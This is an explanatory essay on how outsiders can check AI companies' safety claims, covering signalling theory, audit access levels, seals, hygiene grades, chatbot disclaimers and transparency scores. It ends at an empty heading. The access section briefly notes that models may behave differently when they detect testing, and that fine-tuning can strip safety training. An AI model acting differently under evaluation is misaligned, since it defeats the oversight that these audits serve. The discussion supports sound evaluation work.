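# Checking whether AI systems are as safe as their developers say

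## What it means to check a claim about an AI system

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models make many public statements about safety. They sign pledges to test models before release, place notices under chat windows warning that answers may be wrong, and publish system cards, which report how a new model was tested and the results. Checking such a statement means finding out whether it is true without relying on the company's word. Customers, regulators, insurers and investors all have reasons to want an answer, but few of them can see much of the evidence, because training data, internal test results and usually the model itself stay inside the company. Publishing everything would not solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret.

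By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes, called for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The report compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on the engineering, laws and institutions behind an aircraft rather than on the manufacturer's advertised concern for safety.

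The sample claims in the 2020 report differ widely in how easily they can be checked. One is a promise to follow the data protocols that the company has specified, and an inspector who had the protocol could catch a breach. Another is a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, and it is hard to think of a finding that would contradict it. The report recommends ten ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, bounties for people who find flaws, and secure chips. It also says that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because governments and standards organisations would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

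### Trust and trustworthiness

Checking claims about AI systems should help people trust the systems that deserve it, not simply raise public trust in AI. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls more trust "a stupid aim" and argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him. Misplaced mistrust also does harm. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions parents who exposed children to measles because they mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and refused it.

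On this account, trust is an attitude one party takes toward another, while trustworthiness depends on whether the other party is in fact competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Pollsters can measure trust with a questionnaire. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, and O'Neill thinks the difficulty is fundamental, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness for their false promises to work. A careless developer therefore has a strong incentive to appear careful.

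Audits and other forms of accountability offer indirect evidence. For O'Neill, they should make people behave better and help non-experts decide whom to believe. Accountability can achieve the first without the second. In the lecture's example of medical consent forms, the doctors are probably trustworthy, but the patient cannot understand the form and learns nothing from signing it. The same complaint applies to a long system card that only specialists can read. The lecture also cites polls in which trust fell while accountability grew. This support is weak, since by 2013 O'Neill saw little evidence of any general decline in trust, but the distinction does not depend on the polls.

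In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described a similar aim as calibration, meaning that confidence in a claim should match the strength of the evidence for it. They expected that if nobody could verify claims about AI, some people would blindly trust it and others would blindly reject it.

### A company, a model and a service

"Our AI is safe" can refer to the company's conduct, the model, or the service people use, and evidence about one may be of little help in judging the others.

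Most public pledges concern a company's conduct. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups them under product safety, system security and public trust. The commitments include bounties for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, public reporting on what models can do, and research on risks to society. Good conduct makes a safe model more likely, but a company could keep all eight commitments and still release a model that gives dangerous help, because careful work sometimes misses things.

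A claim about the model concerns the trained network itself, for instance that it cannot give useful instructions for making a pathogen. The service is the model plus everything the company adds to it, such as standing instructions, input and output filters, usage limits and perhaps a search tool. When a chat product refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released product can obscure what the underlying model can do.

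This matters because a filter doesn't stop someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and it may not apply to the company's own staff when they use the model internally. Brundage and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole by one part, such as a single component tested in isolation. They want auditors to examine the organisation as well as its models, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They add that a finding about a service can go out of date within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the software around the model and often the model too.

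### When a label is informative

A label or pledge tells an outsider something only if a safe system is more likely to carry it than an unsafe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(safe | label) = P(label | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(label | safe) × P(safe) + P(label | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Suppose a market has 1,000 products, 300 of which have some safety property, and 90% of those 300 (270 products) are labelled as having it. If 90% of the other 700 (630 products) carry the same label, then 270 of the 900 labelled products have the property. A customer who picks a labelled product therefore has a 30% chance of getting one with the property, the same as if they had ignored the label. If only 10% of the other 700 (70 products) carry the label, then 270 of the 340 labelled products have the property, and the chance rises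 to about 79%.

In both cases, 90% of safe products carry the label. The results differ only because unsafe products carry it at different rates, and nobody can tell that rate from the label itself. If 50% of unsafe products carried the label, a labelled product would have about a 44% chance of being safe. If more than 90% did, the label would be slight evidence that the product is unsafe.

A missing label can also be informative. In the market where 10% of the deficient products carry the label, only 30 of the 660 unlabelled products have the property, so an unlabelled product has about a 5% chance of having it. The share of all products that have the property also makes a large difference. If just 50 of the 1,000 products had it, the same labelling rates of 90% and 10% would produce 140 labelled products. Only 45 of those, or 32%, would have the property, even though the label discriminates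 fairly well.

The same arithmetic applies to test results. A pass is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have passed too. To find out how often safe and unsafe products carry the label, someone has to examine both labelled and unlabelled products without relying on the label.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economics explains the difference between the two rates by what a sender must give up to make the claim, and how that varies between senders. In cheap talk, the sender gives up nothing to send a message and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The report can convey more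 when the two sides' interests are closer.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), gives a version simple enough to calculate. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and here it stands for the safety of a system. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, while the developer wants the buyer's estimate to be too high by an amount b. The developer can report "low" or "high", and the buyer responds to each report with the midpoint of the range it stands for. The reports are believable only if a developer exactly on the boundary between the ranges has no preference between the two estimates, which puts the boundary at 1/2 − 2b. If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the developer can credibly convey only whether the system's safety is above or below 0.3. Once b reaches 0.25, the lower range disappears and the buyer learns nothing from the report.

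A developer with a product to sell usually wants the sale whether or not its claims are true. Wolitzky gives the example of a sender who always wants the same response, and shows that every equilibrium is then uninformative. Safe and unsafe firms make the same claim equally often, as in a market where 90% of each group carries the same label, so the claim doesn't help a buyer tell them apart.

Comparisons can avoid this problem. A seller who wants to sell one of two goods can credibly tell the buyer which is better if the seller gains equally from selling either. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the buyer too. A developer's advice that one of its models suits a task better than another may therefore deserve more belief than its assurance that both are safe, unless it earns more from one of them. Developers also face some risk when they lie.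 *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, disclosure in which a party may withhold information but cannot lie. Developers are somewhere in between because there are laws against deception and employees might speak up.

Actions can sometimes convey information that words can't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are each worth 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, but an amount y costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will get no education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which requires y* to be above 1.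 The more productive workers will get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, education therefore separates the groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

So a signal has to be less of a burden for those who have the quality in question than for those who don't. An expensive advertising campaign fails this test, because a careless developer can buy one at the same price as a careful developer. A refund promise works better because it costs a shop far more if its goods are bad. O'Neill trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, apply the idea to AI and consider a pledge credible when its maker would suffer a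 political, reputational or monetary loss for going back on it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses "fakeability", or how hard it is to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for.

Safety claims in AI often do badly on this measure. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which responsible developers bear the higher cost of safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims and spend less, and they propose audits as the remedy. In Spence's model, however, if half the workers belong to each group, everyone ends up worse off with the education requirement than with no signalling, because everyone would earn 1.5 without it and the cost of the education uses up the better workers' gain. An audit that sorts companies without improving any of them could be wasteful in the same way.

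A penalty for breaking a pledge also deters nobody if breaches are never discovered, so it matters what outsiders can inspect.

### What an assessor can see

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took its colour terms from software testing and added a category for everything outside the model.

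| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Standard test sets; hand-written attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations and the ability to train the model further | Attacks computed from the network itself; study of what it represents internally; retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
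| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from the developer's staff | Review of how the developer built and tested the system; tests aimed at what it missed |

Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but Casper and colleagues argue that it cannot rule out failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An assessor with black-box access can tell the model that the user is conservative or liberal and compare the answers, but finding no difference would cover only the cases tried. With white-box access, the assessor could use classifiers to look for any trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activations. If no classifier could find one, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. Casper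 and colleagues admit that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Retraining the model is a cruder way to check for hidden abilities. A small number of harmful examples has been enough to undo most of the safety training in some language models, which shows that the training had not removed the harmful abilities.

When lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outside testing more carefully. It treats black-box access as the minimum an audit should have, because such access yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves, whatever its inner workings. This is compatible with the criticism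 of Google's claim, since the minimum may not be enough. Test results may also differ from behaviour in use, because the company may serve customers a different version or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Black-box access also varies in quality. An assessor may get the public product with its filters on, or a special version without refusals, and only the second gives a fair idea of what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information and time, which assessors also need, and find that outside evaluators often have too little of all three. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

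Developers object that deep access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. In response, Casper and colleagues suggest practices used in other fields. For example, assessors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants, or run analyses remotely on a model they cannot copy.

Access to the model mostly doesn't help in checking claims about a developer's conduct. Prompting the model can't show, for example, whether managers overruled the safety team the week before a launch. Auditors need records and interviews with staff to find that out. Brundage and colleagues (2026) ask developers to give auditors both, with more access for audits that aim for the higher of their four AI Assurance Levels.

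### Questions to ask of any claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no real help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. Checking this claim starts with establishing what it covers. The claim might be about the model on its own or about the service with its filters running, or it might mean only that the company ran some tests and was satisfied with the results.

The checker could be the developer's own staff, a firm the developer pays, a government institute or anyone with an account. Who controls publication also matters, because developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, and whether the results are published.

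How much a check can establish depends on what access the checkers have and for how long. A week with the product with its filters on supports a much weaker conclusion than a month with the model's weights and the developer's internal test results.

Before testing starts, somebody should be able to name a result that would refute the claim. One example would be that novices who use the model complete the key laboratory steps markedly more often than novices who do not. If the developer would stand by its statement whatever the testers found, the statement is not a verifiable claim in the sense of the 2020 report.

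Even after a thorough assessment, an outsider may still have to trust that the developer handed over all the relevant records and that the model on sale is the one the assessors examined.

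## Trust seals, hygiene grades and chatbot disclaimers

Researchers have used independent evidence to check the privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s and the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. Their results help in judging the disclaimers, certificates and content marks that now come with AI products.

### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year, and its members included Microsoft and eBay. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the web's most visited sites. SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat, rated each site. Its software entered a different email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer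 and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for a smaller rival seal, BBBOnLine.

| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so by the likelihood test the seal was slight evidence that a site was untrustworthy. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

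Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the people its maker least wants. Annuities, which pay out for life, appeal most to people who expect to live long. Similarly, a seal that reassures customers is especially useful to a site they have reason to doubt, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it collected a fee only when it certified a site. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address got 485 messages a week.

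Sites would stop paying for a seal like this if customers learned to ignore it. Edelman suggests that some customers learn slowly or never, so the good reputation of the first members helps to sell the seal to worse ones. SiteAdvisor's ratings fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 (a wider group than the 924 popular sites in the table). The trend is only suggestive, because Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did later.

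TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. That doesn't refute Edelman, since a certifier whose applicants are worse than average can turn away 12% of them and still certify a below-average group. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy, and its rules did not limit how much email a site sent or what its downloads contained. Edelman answers that users treat such seals as a general sign of good business practice. If so, a seal could be accurate about its own criteria and still mislead most people who saw it.

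BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better, but with only three bad sites among 287, the difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, its members did worse, but that difference is not significant either. The closer checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported just 631 certificates in all and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

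In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Fifteen years later it brought a case against TRUSTe. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification of members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had let members describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The settlement required TRUSTe to give up $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting its certification practices (FTC, 2014). TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The case dealt with missed reviews and false descriptions, so it neither confirms nor undermines Edelman's comparison of the sites.

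### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County grades restaurants through inspections they cannot decline. The county had inspected kitchens for years without displaying the results. In December 1997, a month after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county voted to post the results in restaurant windows. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C. Inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. Cities within the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display their grades, and some took months to do so.

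In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that compulsory grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Customers also responded. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. Hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by 20%.

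The third result mattered because the higher scores might not have meant cleaner kitchens. After the county introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Fewer people in hospital would be evidence of a real improvement even if inspectors were inflating scores.

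Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result and showed that it probably had another cause. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illness reports that California law requires from doctors and laboratories. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, that was already receding when grading began. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had largely spared, so their comparison made the recovery look like an effect of the grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

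Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. They found "effects" of about the same size. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their conclusion but reported that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. This is a substantial concession because those counties went through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners therefore still appear to have used the grades, but there is little evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

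### Whether mandatory disclosure helps consumers

The Los Angeles result had become important in a wider argument about laws that make businesses inform their customers. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since 2003, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in Los Angeles in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, businesses present them clearly, and consumers read, understand and use them, which they argue consumers seldom do. A single loan agreement or set of software terms can be too long for most people to read, and nobody could study all the disclosures they receive in a year. Simpler forms help less than reformers hope, because the decisions themselves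 are complicated. In their view, lawmakers keep passing disclosure mandates because the mandates cost the government little and offend few people.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already offered an answer in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They accept that many schemes fail, but argue that disclosure can work if people get usable facts when they are making a choice, and if businesses notice that those choices have changed and respond. Their model case was restaurant grades, but Ho and colleagues point out that all the evidence for it came from Los Angeles. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as a successful simplification, though they later doubted the 20% figure.

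Even after the re-analysis, the revenue figures support Fung, Graham and Weil's claim that a letter grade in a restaurant window can change where people eat. The grades are weaker evidence that disclosure makes the product safer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is also weaker when the readers are regulators or specialists, as they are for much of what California requires frontier AI developers to publish.

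### Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

A chatbot's medical disclaimer is a label that the model generates along with its answer, usually a sentence such as "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included one. They used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question or image three times to every model that could handle it. They counted only explicit statements about the model's limits as disclaimers, which excluded advice to see a doctor.

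In answers to the written questions, the disclaimer rate was 26.3% for 2022 models, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The downward trend is fairly clear, but the yearly averages are based on few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model, and most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers.

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, while the other three 2025 models gave almost none. A simple average of the four models is about 10%.

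More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. The correlation was −0.64 across all image types and strongest for mammograms, at −0.70. It was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images considered separately. Sharma and colleagues see this pattern as dangerous because even an accurate model makes mistakes, and users may take a confident answer for a professional opinion. The correlation doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because their models had improved, since newer models could be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons.

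A patient usually reads one answer from one model and needs to know whether it is dangerous. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) checked whether disclaimers help with that in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye problems, put each to both models five times, and judged which answers could cause harm. For DeepSeek R1, disclaimers and harmful answers were almost unrelated. For ChatGPT-4o, the relation was weak and in the wrong direction, with somewhat more harm where disclaimers were rarer. All ten answers about a damaged cornea were potentially harmful, but DeepSeek R1 attached a disclaimer to all five of its answers and ChatGPT-4o attached none. On dry eyes, DeepSeek R1 gave five disclaimers and no harmful answers. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the study found no sign that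 a disclaimer marks the answers a patient should distrust.

Disclaimer rates depend heavily on what researchers count and ask. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and counted advice to see a professional as well as disclaimers. Some 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, did so explicitly in 89% of its answers. Images may also affect the rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, asked ten models about back pain in November 2025 and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 14 of 50 answers to cases with scans. Yet in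 *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, while versions of the same model gave them for at most 12% of mammograms in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

In the study by Reis and colleagues, all four models recommended care more urgently when the doctor and psychologist who rated the questions had judged the case more urgent. A patient can learn something about the symptoms from this advice, but not whether the rest of the answer is right. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. This might remind people that they are not talking to a doctor, but it wouldn't show which answers are bad. A missing disclaimer doesn't show whether an answer is sound either, because it may result from the wording of the question or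 a change in training.

### Certificates and AI-content labels

Businesses that buy AI products are more likely to see a certificate than a disclaimer. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which comprises the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to run its AI work. An outside certification body reviews the system and certifies that a stated part of the organisation has one and follows it. The standard sets no maximum error rate or behavioural test for models, so two certified developers could sell models that behave very differently. A buyer who takes the certificate as proof that a model is safe makes much the same mistake as a visitor who took TRUSTe's privacy seal as proof that a download was safe.

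The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to assessing the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It combines a review of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data, and requires new tests at least every three months. Repeated tests suit software that changes often, and they should be harder for a bad agent to pass than a questionnaire, though how much harder depends on the tests. Finding out would take a comparison like Edelman's, of certified and uncertified agents on tests that the certifier did not choose.

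Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires labels about where content comes from. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Those who use AI to make deepfakes or publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose it, but the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and by December 2026 the duties apply to newly released systems. The European Commission had proposed a longer transition for machine-readable marking by generators already on the market.

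These labels cover only the origin of content, so an accurate AI-written summary gets the same mark as a made-up one. A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated, since someone may have removed the mark or used a generator whose maker ignores the law.

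## Scoring what AI companies disclose and promise

Most customers will never read a company's system cards, policies and pledges, so several groups of researchers read them and publish grades. Some grade how much a company discloses, while others grade what it has promised or how responsibly it seems to behave. All of them rely heavily on the companies' own statements, which limits what a high grade can show.

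### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind that runs a chatbot). A company gets one point for each of 100 questions it answers in enough detail. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse.

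Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 companies to write a report answering every question in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven agreed, and the researchers used public documents to write reports for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two members of the team scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the others by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

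The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable, although Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the latest result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). In 2023 the researchers considered only what companies had already published. In 2024 they let companies submit new information, which accounts for much of that year's rise. For 2025 they revised the questions, of which 55 are new, 36 are altered and 9 are unchanged. Some are also stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

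The set of companies scored also changed. Four companies scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies with scores in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Changes within this group varied widely. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score, since companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, compared with 25 for the others.

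The individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the project.

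### What a point rewards

Question 48 asks whether the developer tests the model for risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model. To earn the point, a developer must give figures for most of the risks it says it considered. The instructions include a sample answer in which attempts to get harmful output succeed 1% of the time for harassment and 12% for bioweapons design. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, on the o3 model, gives OpenAI the point because the company had published figures for each risk on its list.

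A developer that reported a success rate of 90% for bioweapons design would get the same point. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, since the public would have learned something important, but it means the point is not evidence that the risks are low. Question 26, on the energy used in training, is even more lenient. A developer that cannot get the figure from its computing supplier earns the point by explaining what information it lacks and why.

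The scorers compare each answer with the requirements of the question, but the method Wan and colleagues describe has no step for checking whether the answer is true. This hardly matters for some questions, because anyone can read a company's terms of use or try to download its model. Other answers are nearly impossible to check from outside. For example, IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Wan and colleagues gave IBM the point for this, though they say outsiders would find such a figure very difficult to estimate.

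The index is more useful for showing what companies leave out. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published test results on what their models could do, but only four published results on risks when they released the model. Only IBM published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities. If they overlap, a model may do well because it has already seen the questions.

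### Disclosure, safety and open weights

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, and it includes all 34 points for disclosing what went into the model. IBM wrote about the score in an article titled *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, which claims more than the score can support, since a company could score 95 by thoroughly describing an unsafe model. IBM's disclosures give customers information they can use, but customers still have to decide whether the results are good enough. For example, IBM's published scores on a test of harmful answers ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better).

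Transparency also differs from releasing a model's weights for download. Five of the 13 companies release the weights of their main model. They averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. Of the other three, DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and does not release its weights, scored 72.

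Releasing a model's weights earns only one of the 100 points, yet it gives every outsider the white-box access that assessors of closed models have to negotiate for. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, remove its safety training and test whether it will help with a dangerous request, all without contacting DeepSeek. The weights are much less useful for finding out whether the company trained the model on pirated books. An outsider would need a disclosure about the training data and some reason to believe it.

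### The White House commitments

Grading a promise should include checking whether the company kept it. Nobody set up a way to monitor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores the original 15 signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two of the paper's authors scored every company on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which included a general promise to work on "advancing privacy".

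The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

Companies scored highest, at 92% on average, on the commitment to help people identify AI-generated sound and images. That average is inflated because many companies got full marks for having no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

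A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. When Wan and colleagues asked about protection against theft of the model weights a few months later, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time, so at least some of the earlier silence didn't reflect a lack of protection. The zeros are more damaging on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme won't attract many reports if outsiders can't find out about it. The average score on that commitment was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

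The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Its authors gave credit for any helpful step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. They also question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

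### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

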